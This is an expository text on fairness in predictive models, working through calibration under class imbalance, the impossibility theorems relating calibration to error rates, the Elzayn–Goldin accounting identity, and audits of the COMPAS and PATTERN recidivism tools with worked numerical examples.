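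With enough features, a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly in the training data, even though they overlap in the population. The support vector machine picks the boundary with the widest margin. Within each class, the scores of new cases are normally distributed, but every training case that would have fallen short of the margin ends up exactly on it. Shifting a few minority cases this way takes less distortion than shifting many majority cases, so the minority class is affected more. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and a 15% minority, more than half the minority cases lay on the margin. New cases aren't shifted this way, so the classifier misses many new minority cases even though it classified every training case correctly.

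Lyu and colleagues prove that calibration error falls as the number of cases per feature rises. Their evidence about rarity comes from simulations with 1,000 cases and 500 features, in which predicted probabilities became more inflated as the minority class shrank.

That doesn't show that imbalance alone inflates probabilities, however, because Lyu and colleagues corrected for imbalance before measuring calibration. They moved the boundary to make the error rates of the two classes equal. In their population, the true log-odds are the sum of a term for the features and a base-rate term, ln(π/(1 − π)). The correction sets the classifier's intercept to about zero, which removes the base-rate term. With a 5% minority, this alone adds 2.9 to the log-odds. At least some of the inflation is therefore the same shift that resampling causes, on top of the effect of overfitting. Without the correction,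 the classifier erred in the opposite direction and missed nearly all minority cases when they were very rare.

Theory supports moving the threshold. Lyu and colleagues prove that rebalancing the margin of a support vector machine changes only the intercept of the boundary, not its direction, so for this classifier, correcting the imbalance is the same as moving the threshold.

### Balancing each group separately

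When a developer balances the whole training set once, everyone's log-odds shift by the same amount. If the model fits every group well, a single correction restores calibration in all of them. If the developer instead balances each group separately, the shift depends on the group's base rate.

*Fair-Net* (Datta and Swamidass, 2021) used this kind of balancing for some of the models in its experiments on sex and race. One task was to predict from American census data who earned more than $50,000. There were 14.7 low earners for every high earner among Black women, and 4.3 among Black men. If a developer trains a separate model for each group and balances the classes in each, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 6% chance of a high income for a Black woman and a 19% chance for a Black man, even if both models fit their data perfectly.

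Fair-Net is a neural network with two outputs. One trains on classes balanced within each group and is used only to improve the ranking, while the other trains on the original class mix and supplies the probabilities. Fair-Net had a lower ECE in every group than the models Datta and Swamidass compared it with. But two of the three types of comparison model had trained on balanced classes without any correction afterwards, which would have made them miscalibrated. An ordinary network trained on the original mix would have been a better comparison.

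## Theorems: calibration within groups and equal error rates

A score that is calibrated in every group can still produce far more false alarms in one group than in another. In 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, several researchers proved that such differences are nearly always unavoidable when the groups have different base rates.

### An example with two groups

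Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and everybody gets a score of 0.2 or 0.6. In both groups, the outcome occurs for 20% of the people who score 0.2 and 60% of those who score 0.6. The groups differ only in how many people get each score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.2 | 500 (100 positive) | 900 (180 positive) |
| People with a score of 0.6 | 500 (300 positive) | 100 (60 positive) |
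| Base rate | 40% | 24% |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 200/600 = 33% | 40/760 = 5% |
| True positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 300/400 = 75% | 60/240 = 25% |

Negative members of A are over six times as likely to be above the threshold as negative members of B. This gives A more reason to complain if people above the threshold are jailed. But if they get a useful treatment, B has more reason to complain, because three quarters of its positive members don't get it.

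### Chouldechova's equation

*Error-rate balance* means that the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *Predictive parity* means that people above the threshold are equally likely to be positive in each group. The example satisfies predictive parity, since 60% of the people above the threshold are positive in both groups. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a decision rule with predictive parity can't also have error-rate balance if the base rates differ.

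The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of positives above the threshold. It equals 1 minus the false negative rate.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of negatives above the threshold.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positives among the people above the threshold.

In a group of N people, there are TPR × pN true positives and FPR × (1 − p)N false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

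FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN,

and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are equal, so their false positive rates differ in proportion to the odds of their base rates. The only exceptions are rules that produce no false positives or no true positives.

The equation gives a false positive rate of 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.33 for group A and 0.316 × 0.667 × 0.25 = 0.05 for group B, so the rate is 6.3 times as high in A. The difference in the odds of the base rates accounts for a factor of 2.1, and the difference in true positive rates accounts for the other factor of 3. If B had the same TPR and PPV as A, its false positive rate would be 16%, about half of A's. Under the theorem, the error rates must differ, but the gap can be much larger than the base rates alone require.

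When outcomes are rare, the gap in false positive rates between groups may look small. If two groups have base rates of 1% and 2%, and both have a PPV of 20% and a TPR of 50%, their false positive rates are 2% and 4%. But that means about 200 false alarms per 10,000 people in the first group and 400 in the second.

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* gives a lower bound on the gap in error rates for the common case where one group's share of the people at each score rises with the score, as A's does here. In that case, at least one of the two error rates must differ between the groups by at least as much as the outcome rates do.

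### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result without a threshold, using average scores instead of error rates. *Balance for the negative class* means that the negatives have the same average score in each group, and *balance for the positive class* means the same for the positives. Under their theorem, a score can have both kinds of balance and be calibrated within groups only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

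Let x be the average score of a group's negatives and y that of its positives. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of positives, so the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p.

Rearranged, this is

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If both groups have the same x and y but different base rates, both equations can hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the example, the average predicted probability for negatives is 0.33 in A and 0.22 in B, and for positives it is 0.50 in A and 0.30 in B.

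The proof applies whether the scores come from an algorithm that uses group membership, an algorithm that ignores it, or a human judge. Equal base rates make all three conditions possible but don't guarantee them. For example, if a third group had A's base rate of 40% and everyone in it had a score of 0.4, its negatives would have an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 in A.

One might hope to escape the theorem by asking for less than calibration. *Base rate tracking* requires only that the average score exceed or fall short of the base rate by the same amount in every group. Adding 0.1 to every score in the example would destroy calibration but preserve base rate tracking. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that the conflict remains. A group's average score minus its base rate is

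(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y).

If two groups have the same values of this difference, x and y, then either their base rates are equal or x + 1 − y is zero, which again means perfect prediction. Using a ratio instead of the difference doesn't help either.

By the same algebra, if a score is balanced, meaning that x and y are equal across groups, the groups' average scores differ by only y − x times the gap in base rates. With a gap of 16 percentage points and y − x = 0.2, the average scores would be 3.2 points apart. An imperfect score can therefore be balanced only if it understates the gap in base rates.

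Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, add a third criterion, that scores have the same distribution in both groups. The other two are that the groups have the same outcome rate at each score (calibration) and the same score distribution within each outcome class. They prove that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the three. Calibration conflicts with the third criterion because a calibrated score's average in each group must equal that group's base rate.

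Their main theorem is that meeting any finite list of such criteria cannot guarantee that a model is fair. They treat the difference between two groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures that vector in one direction, so a finite list always leaves some directions unmeasured. However, a criterion can be almost any function of the recorded facts, and the one that a model violates may have no moral importance.

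### The accounting identity

The impossibility theorems describe the case in which every criterion holds exactly. Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation that relates the size of the failures to the accuracy of the score when some criteria don't hold. The equation requires the score to be calibrated in the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group.

The equation adds up two kinds of gap between A and B. Miscalibration within groups, δ_C, is, as before, the gap in outcome rates at the same score. *Imbalance*, δ_B, compares the average scores of people who have the same outcome. Each gap is A's figure minus B's, with a weight equal to the share of the population at that score or outcome, times a(1 − a), where a is A's share of those people. Gaps therefore count most where there are many people from both groups. The identity is

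δ_C + δ_B = MSE × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)],

where MSE is the mean squared error, also known as the Brier score, and the bracket is A's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

In the example, δ_C is zero because the score is calibrated in both groups. The imbalance has two parts:

| Outcome | Share of population | A's share | Weight | Gap in average score | Weight × gap |
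|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.32 | 0.625 | 0.0750 | 0.200 | 0.0150 |
| Negative | 0.68 | 0.441 | 0.1676 | 0.112 | 0.0188 |

The mean squared error is 0.184, and A's share of the positives exceeds its share of the negatives by 0.1838. The budget is 0.184 × 0.1838 = 0.0338, which equals 0.0150 + 0.0188.

The proof starts from the covariance between group and outcome, here 0.0400. Because the score is calibrated overall, this covariance equals δ_C plus the covariance between group and score. The latter is δ_B plus a part, here 0.0062, that arises because positives have higher scores than negatives. Subtracting this part from 0.0400 leaves the budget, δ_B + δ_C = 0.0338. A more accurate score separates positives from negatives more widely, which makes this part larger and the budget smaller. For a perfect score, the two covariances are equal and the budget is zero.

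Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows. If all the gaps are zero, the right-hand side must also be zero, which requires either perfect prediction or equal base rates.

The identity also applies when a developer removes one kind of gap by making the scores less accurate. Suppose everybody in the example gets a score of 0.32, the overall base rate. The average scores are then balanced, but people with the same score have a 40% risk in A and a 24% risk in B. The mean squared error rises to 0.2176, and the budget rises to 0.0400, all of which is miscalibration.

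Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on data about reoffending, income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model on increasing numbers of features, recalibrated them, and estimated the gaps with 20 equal-mass bins. The totals closely matched the identity and fell as accuracy improved. Since the identity is a theorem, the agreement mainly shows that the estimates work in samples of ordinary size.

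A second experiment tested fairness methods from two software libraries and a logistic regression with a penalty for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other, and they often lost accuracy, which enlarged the budget. As the regression's penalty grew, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total rose. In the reoffending data, reducing the imbalance among positives increased the imbalance among negatives so much that it changed sign.

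Elzayn and Goldin's conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements holds for the total but not always for each gap, because the terms can have opposite signs and cancel. Suppose a new test predicts every outcome in group A perfectly and leaves B's scores unchanged. The mean squared error falls to 0.084 and the budget to 0.0154, less than half its former size. But the average score of the positives is now 1.0 in A and 0.3 in B, a gap of 0.7, up from 0.2. The budget is small because the weighted gaps, +0.0525 for the positives and −0.0371 for the negatives, largely cancel. Elzayn and Goldin point out that a regulator could limit the absolute gaps instead, but then a smaller budget no longer guarantees a fairer score.

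The weights cause a further problem when the outcome is rare. Dividing all the scores and risks in the example by 20 gives scores of 0.01 and 0.03 and base rates of 2% and 1.2%. At a threshold of 0.02, the true positive rates are still 75% and 25%, but the budget falls from 0.0338 to 0.0020, and the positives' share of it falls from 44% to 2%. A small budget is therefore not evidence that a score treats the positives in both groups alike.

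The identity requires overall calibration, which also limits its use in audits. A model trained on balanced classes isn't calibrated overall. An auditor could recalibrate the model first, but the result would describe the recalibrated scores, not the ones in use.

For outcomes measured on a scale, the conflict can disappear. Elzayn and Goldin imagine an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a score of 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group and outcome are unrelated. In both groups, the average outcome at each score equals the score, and people with the same outcome always have the same score. This is a special case, because the score perfectly predicts which half someone is in. Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the impossibility returns.

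### Equalising one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked whether a developer who insists on calibration can still equalise one kind of error between groups. They defined the false positive rate as x, the average score of people without the outcome, and the false negative rate as 1 − y, where y is the average score of people with the outcome. In a calibrated group with base rate p, (1 − p)x = p(1 − y), so the two error rates are proportional, and any change that preserves calibration and raises one also raises the other. If nobody can improve the scores of the group with the higher error, the developer can equalise the error only by making the other group's scores worse.

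Their method does this by withholding information. It picks people at random from the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the same base rate as the whole group.

Suppose B's scores were better than in the example, so its positives averaged 0.45 instead of 0.30. A's positives average 0.50. If a random half of A gets the score 0.40, the average for A's positives falls to 0.45, matching B's. But the gap between the two groups' average scores for negatives widens from 0.16 to 0.19, and half the people in A no longer have an individual prediction.

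Even this is impossible with B's original scores. B's positives have an average score of 0.30, while A's would still average 0.40 if everyone in A got the base rate. Equalising the negatives' average scores is also impossible, because A's average is 0.33 and B's can't rise above 0.24, so only better information would help.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error, and that equalising two different weighted sums of the error rates again requires perfect prediction. They tried the method on three data sets. In income data, equalising the false negative rates of men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. In heart disease data, the weighted errors of middle-aged and older adults were already nearly equal, so the method changed little. For COMPAS scores, it could not equalise the false positive rates of Black and white defendants. Pleiss and colleagues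 doubt that people would accept random withholding in medicine or criminal justice, and suggest that developers may have to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

### What depends on the threshold

Without a threshold, there are no false positives to count, so the conflict in Chouldechova's equation doesn't arise. Calibration still conflicts with balanced average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed, and with equal distributions of scores.

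A threshold can also create gaps between groups when the scores satisfy all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. In group C, half the people have a score of 0.2 and half have 0.4. In group D, 80% have 0.25 and 20% have 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, both groups have a base rate of 30%, with an average score of 0.333 among positives and 0.286 among negatives. Nobody in C scores above a threshold of 0.45, but a third of the positives and a seventh of the negatives in D do. At a threshold of 0.22, predictive parity fails because the people above the threshold have a 40% risk in C and a 30% risk in D.

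In other cases, a threshold removes a conflict. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) has an example in which the first group has 40 positives and 10 negatives and the second has 10 positives and 40 negatives. In each group, all the positives and a fifth of the negatives get a high score, and everyone else gets 0. Calibration requires a high score of 40/42, or 0.95, in the first group and 10/18, or 0.56, in the second. At a threshold of 0.5, both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 20%. Their average scores still differ, as the theorem requires, but the decisions depend only on which side of the threshold a score falls on.

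*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that a calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions at threshold t if and only if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least t among the selected people and below t among the rest. When the decisions meet this condition, one such score gives each selected person the outcome rate of their group's selected members, and each unselected person the rate of its unselected members. The developer then looks for decisions that meet this condition and also have equal error rates.

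In the example with groups A and B, if the scores contain all the available information, the only such solution at a threshold of 0.5 is to select nobody. At a threshold of 0.4, one solution is to select about 214 of the 500 people in A with a risk of 0.6, chosen at random, and in B all 100 people with a risk of 0.6 plus about 86 of the 900 with a risk of 0.2, also chosen at random. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 14% and a true positive rate of 32%. Calibrated scores lead to these decisions if the people selected score 0.60 in A and 0.42 in B, and the others score 0.35 in A and 0.20 in B.

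Net benefit at the threshold of 0.4 falls sharply in this case, from 0.100 to 0.038, because more than half the people in A with a risk of 0.6 miss selection, while almost a tenth of the people in B with a risk of 0.2 are selected. Predictive parity is also lost, since the selected people have an average risk of 60% in A and 42% in B. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, so they can't have both equal error rates and equal PPVs.

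With richer data, the loss from equalizing error rates can be much smaller. Reich and Vijaykumar used an American household survey with over 1,800 features to simulate a lender who approves people with a probability of repayment above about 0.9. They required equal true positive rates for people with more and less education but let the false positive rates differ. This requirement changed the share of creditworthy people approved from 79.5% to 72.7% among those with more education and from 66.1% to 72.7% among those with less. The lender's loss, on a scale that weights a bad loan ten times as heavily as refusing a good borrower, rose only from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving out sensitive features instead was worse for both groups and the lender, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591.

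Reich and Vijaykumar also equalised the error rates of decisions based on COMPAS scores while keeping the scores calibrated, although Pleiss and colleagues had found calibration incompatible with equal error rates for the same tool. Both results can hold because Pleiss and colleagues measured error rates by average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar measured them by decisions at a known threshold. If users choose a different threshold, the error rates may no longer be equal. Reich and Vijaykumar can keep them equal across a range of thresholds by giving nobody a score in that range, but this makes the scores less accurate and a solution harder to find.

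### Why a sound predictor performs differently across groups

Unequal error rates can result from a bad model or from differences between the groups that even the best possible model would reflect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a model that gives the true probability for each combination of recorded facts would perform in each group. The results depend on how the groups differ and whether the model uses group membership.

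| How the groups differ | Does a model that ignores group membership guarantee calibration within groups? | Does it guarantee equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different recorded facts, but the same risk for the same facts | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift: the same mix of facts, but different risks for the same facts | No | No |
| Label shift: different base rates, but the same symptoms among the sick and among the healthy | No | Yes |
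| Presentation shift: equal base rates, but different symptoms | No | No |

If the model uses group membership, it is calibrated within groups in all four cases, but equal error rates are not guaranteed in any of them.

Under label shift, giving a model information about the group can improve calibration within groups but make error rates unequal. Suppose a test detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups, and the disease affects 5% of one group and 20% of the other. A positive result means a risk of 30% in the first group and 67% in the second. A model that uses only the test result has equal error rates but is miscalibrated in each group. A model that also uses group membership can give the correct risks, but a threshold of 0.5 then selects nobody from the first group, so the error rates differ.

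To find out where a gap comes from, Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population to match one group's recorded facts, outcomes or scores. In the example with groups A and B, an auditor could reweight all 2,000 people so that 90% have a score of 0.2, as in B. The true positive rate is then 25% and the false positive rate is 5%, the same as B's. The gap in error rates therefore comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of scores, not from a difference in what a score means.

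In simulations, the reweighted comparisons generally matched the theory. Pfohl and colleagues also used American census data to predict income and enrolment in public health insurance, and compared the predictions' performance across racial and ethnic groups. The recorded facts explained much of the difference for income but generally not for insurance, where adding group membership improved the predictions for nearly every group.

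A gap that disappears after reweighting may still be harmful. If people with the same recorded facts have the same risk in both groups, even a very bad model that ignores group membership passes the comparison based on those facts. Its worst errors may be for people whose recorded facts are common in only one group, and the reweighting treats those errors as part of the difference between the groups. Comparisons based on scores can also miss a model that ignores useful information.

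The analysis also assumes that the data represent the population. Suppose that, in one group, people with the outcome are only half as likely to enter the data as everyone else. A score of 0.2 that is calibrated in the data would correspond to a real risk of 33% in that group, and an analyst could not detect the error from the data alone.

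## Audits of scores that predict reoffending

The theorems on calibration and error rates grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a risk assessment that the company Northpointe (now equivant) sells to American criminal justice agencies. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and separate scores for violent reoffending and for missing a court date. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Defendants answer a questionnaire of 137 items, but most of these assess the person's needs and are not used in the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

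### The Broward County data

The data come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica. Judges in Broward County, Florida, use COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. About 4% of the matches in a random check were wrong. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. The main comparison covers 7,214 people and treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

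| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| New arrest among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest among those with a low score | 35% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores predict equally well in both groups. ProPublica's figures also support this claim. The rates of 63% and 59% are close, and the score ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. Its concordance (a version of the AUC that allows for time) was 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

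In Chouldechova's equation, the difference in base rates multiplies the false positive rate of Black defendants by 1.6, their higher true positive rate multiplies it by 1.4, and their slightly higher positive predictive value reduces it by 15%. Together these factors give the observed ratio of 1.9.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. Because the regression adjusts for later reoffending, it tests for balance between the groups, which even a well-calibrated score can lack.

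### Equal arrest rates at each score

COMPAS scores rank defendants' risk on a scale from 1 to 10, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70% probability of a new arrest. An auditor therefore can't compare the score directly with the rate of new arrests, and can only check whether people with the same score have the same rate in every group. If they do, a single recalibration map from scores to rates produces probabilities that are calibrated within every group. Chouldechova plotted the rate at each score in ProPublica's data and found similar rates for Black and white defendants.

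Those comparisons are imprecise. Black defendants were spread fairly evenly over the ten scores, with about 370 at each, but most white defendants had low scores. If 100 white defendants have a given high score and the arrest rate is near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups' arrest rates extends 11 percentage points either way.

Grouping the scores gives more precise estimates. Among people with a medium or high score, the arrest rate was 4 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, with a 95% interval from 0 to 8. Among people with a low score, it was 6 points higher, with an interval from 3 to 9. If anything, the scores understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants. But some of this gap may come from the grouping. White defendants had lower scores overall, so those in the low category probably had a lower average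 score than Black defendants in the same category.

Later researchers found faults in the data and in ProPublica's account of the formula. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an important error in the two-year data sets: ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but had kept many who did. This inflates the base rate. If three in ten of the recorded reoffenders should have been left out, regardless of their score, the base rate would fall from 45% to 36%, and the arrest rate among people with a medium or high score would fall from 61% to 53%. The false positive and false negative rates would not change, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. The error therefore affects the evidence on calibration more than ProPublica's main finding. A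 comparison between groups is still valid if the error inflated both groups' arrest rates by the same proportion.

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct the secret COMPAS formula. Its results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about the formula and suggest that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. A data entry error can seriously harm a defendant, but an audit of recorded scores already includes such mistakes because it compares arrests with the scores that judges saw.

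Less is known about other ethnic groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) reports evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. Among defendants with low scores, ProPublica's survival model put the arrest rate for Hispanic defendants 6% below that for white defendants, but the 95% interval runs from 22% below to 13% above. The data are too sparse to show whether a low score means the same risk of arrest for both groups.

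### Women and men with the same label

The clearest miscalibration in ProPublica's data is by sex. Within two years, 61.2% of the men labelled high risk had reoffended, compared with 47.5% of the women. ProPublica gives no confidence interval for the difference, but even if only 200 women and 1,000 men had that label, the 95% interval would run from about 6 to 21 percentage points. A judge who assumes that "high risk" means the same for both sexes will overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

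Leaving sex out of a model can cause this kind of error. Suppose that, among people with the same age and criminal record, 60% of the men and 45% of the women reoffend, and that a fifth of the defendants are women, roughly as in Broward County. A model that cannot use sex has to give all of them the same score. Its best score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%, which is 12 points too high for the women and 3 points too low for the men. More data would help only if they included other facts that account for the difference. Northpointe offers a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

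### Violent reoffending

ProPublica also tested the score for violent reoffending, which covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. It reported that 20% of the people predicted to reoffend violently did so, compared with 61% of those predicted to reoffend by the general score. These figures are positive predictive values, and they differ almost entirely because violent reoffending has a lower base rate.

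| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45% | 11% |
| New arrest among those with a medium or high score | 61% | 20% |
| New arrest among those with a low score | 31% | 8% |
| True positive rate divided by false positive rate | 1.94 | 1.89 |

The last row shows that the two scores separate reoffenders from others about equally well. A medium or high score multiplies the odds of reoffending by 1.9 for both. For general reoffending, the odds rise from 0.82 to 1.59, a probability of 61%. For violent reoffending, they rise from 0.13 to 0.24, a probability of 20%, so four out of five people with a medium or high violence score are false positives.

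Calibration within groups is also harder to judge when outcomes are rare. Of the people with a medium or high violence score, 21% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants had a new arrest for violence. The gap for general reoffending was also 4 percentage points, but the rate for Black defendants was only 7% higher than the rate for white defendants there, compared with 23% higher for violence. Only 77 of the white defendants with these scores had a new arrest for violence, so the 95% interval for the Black rate relative to the white rate runs from 2% lower to 55% higher. ProPublica found no significant racial difference in how the violence score performed, but it could easily have missed a substantial one.

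### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to assess the risk of every federal prisoner and to test its assessment tool every year. The tool, PATTERN, adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes, then sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days they spend in programmes. Those at minimum or low risk on both the general and the violent scale can earn 15 days. Those at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have their credits applied.

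As of January 2026, the latest test was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Prisons* (2026) and the list in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*. It covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women released from federal prison in the year to September 2019. General reoffending meant any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years. The base rate for general reoffending was 46.8% for men and 31.4% for women, and for violent reoffending it was 18.9% for men and 5.5% for women.

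PATTERN has separate models and cut points for men and women, and its labels for general reoffending correspond to fairly similar reoffending rates for both. In the low category, 31% of men and 34% of women reoffended, and in the medium category, 59% of men and 56% of women did. The gap was clear only in the high category, at 78% for men and 70% for women. The labels for violence are less comparable. Among people labeled high risk, 39% of men but 21% of women reoffended violently, though the women's rate is based on 12 violent reoffenders among 56 women.

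The National Institute of Justice used regressions to test for racial differences in reoffending among people of the same sex with the same number of PATTERN points. The table shows how much each group's reoffending rate differs from that of white people, in percentage points. A negative figure means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to that of white people. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

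| | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

Like COMPAS, PATTERN does not produce probabilities, so these figures cannot show which group's scores are wrong. A gap of −6.6 could mean that Black men's scores are too high, white men's are too low, or both.

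The general tool overpredicts the risk of Black men and women relative to that of white people, and the violent tool underpredicts it. The errors for men differ in percentage points but are about the same size on the odds scale. At the same score, a Black man's odds are 0.71 times a white man's for general reoffending and 1.46 times for violent reoffending. The estimates for violence among women are weak because the whole sample has only 285 female violent reoffenders. No racial group has more than 92 of them, well below the 200 that statisticians recommend for a calibration curve.

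The published counts also show how broad categories can hide miscalibration. This table gives the share of men in each category who reoffended.

| General risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| Minimum and low together | 26% | 28% | 27% | 53% |

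Black men reoffended less than white men at every risk level. But when the two lower levels are combined, Black men appear to reoffend slightly more, because a much larger share of the white men were at minimum risk. The same effect could explain some of the gap between Black and white defendants with low COMPAS scores. The result for Native American men has no such ambiguity, since more than half of those PATTERN placed in the two lower levels reoffended.

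In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had more false positives even though their scores, if anything, understated their risk relative to white defendants. In PATTERN's general scale for men, both false positives and calibration were unfavorable to Black men. The false positive rate was 41% for Black men and 19% for white men, and among men scored as medium or high risk, 66% of Black men reoffended, compared with 72% of white men. The difference in base rates does not justify the second gap, which is in calibration.

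### The Justice Department's response

According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*, developers removed two items from an early version of PATTERN because they might worsen racial disparities. After reviewers found scoring errors in version 1.2, the developers built version 1.3, which did not change the size of the racial differences in prediction. In 2022 the attorney general changed the cut points for the general scales, which reduced the disparity in who gets which label. People from different groups with the same number of points still reoffend at different rates.

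The institute calls these differences its leading concern about PATTERN. It reported that overprediction had increased for Black men and women since the previous test and decreased for Hispanic men. Some of these changes may be noise. The figure for Black women rose from 6.9 to 7.9 points, but the standard error of the reoffending rate for the 1,237 Black women in the sample is already 1.3 points. In 2023 the institute hired another statistician to look for remedies, and the prison bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on data about reconvictions. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether those data would be usable.

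### Arrests as a stand-in for offences

All these audits compare scores with arrests, although judges and prison officials want to know about offences. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested for things they did not do. If arrests miss the same share of offences in every group, the scores are too low for everybody, but comparisons between groups remain fair. If the share differs between groups, a score can badly misestimate the risk of offending even when it is perfectly calibrated to arrests.

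Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups, A and B, reoffend. Police catch half the reoffenders in group A and all those in group B, and arrest no innocent people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People with a new arrest | 200 | 400 |
| Score given to everyone | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An auditor with arrest records would find perfect calibration in both groups. The score matches the true risk of reoffending in B but is only half the true risk in A. A judge who detained everyone with a score above 0.3 would detain all of B and none of A, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. If the developer corrected A's score to 0.4, the auditor would conclude that the new score overstated A's risk by 20 percentage points.

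If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, PATTERN's general scale overstates Black men's relative risk of offending by more than 6.6 points, and its violent scale may understate that risk by less than 4.9 points, or not at all. Arrest records cannot show whether this is the case, just as records of health costs cannot show how much care patients needed.

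Counting reconvictions instead of rearrests would exclude arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject. But reconvictions depend on the decisions of prosecutors and judges as well as the police, and they still miss undetected offences. The National Institute of Justice hopes that using them might reduce some of the measured differences between groups. Smaller differences would not show that the scores predicted offending any better.

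### Outcomes of people who stay in custody

People in jail have little chance to commit a new offence outside, so an audit can only use the outcomes of people who are free. This matters most before trial, when judges choose whom to release and may know things that the score leaves out.

For example, take two groups of 100 people, all with a score of 0.6. In each group, half the people have a risk of 0.8 and half have a risk of 0.4, so the score is right on average. In group A the judge can tell who is who, perhaps because some have made threats, and detains the 50 higher-risk people. In group B the judge has no such information and detains 50 people at random. Of those released, 40% in A and about 60% in B reoffend. An auditor would conclude that the score overstates A's risk by 20 points, even though the groups differ only in what the judge knew.

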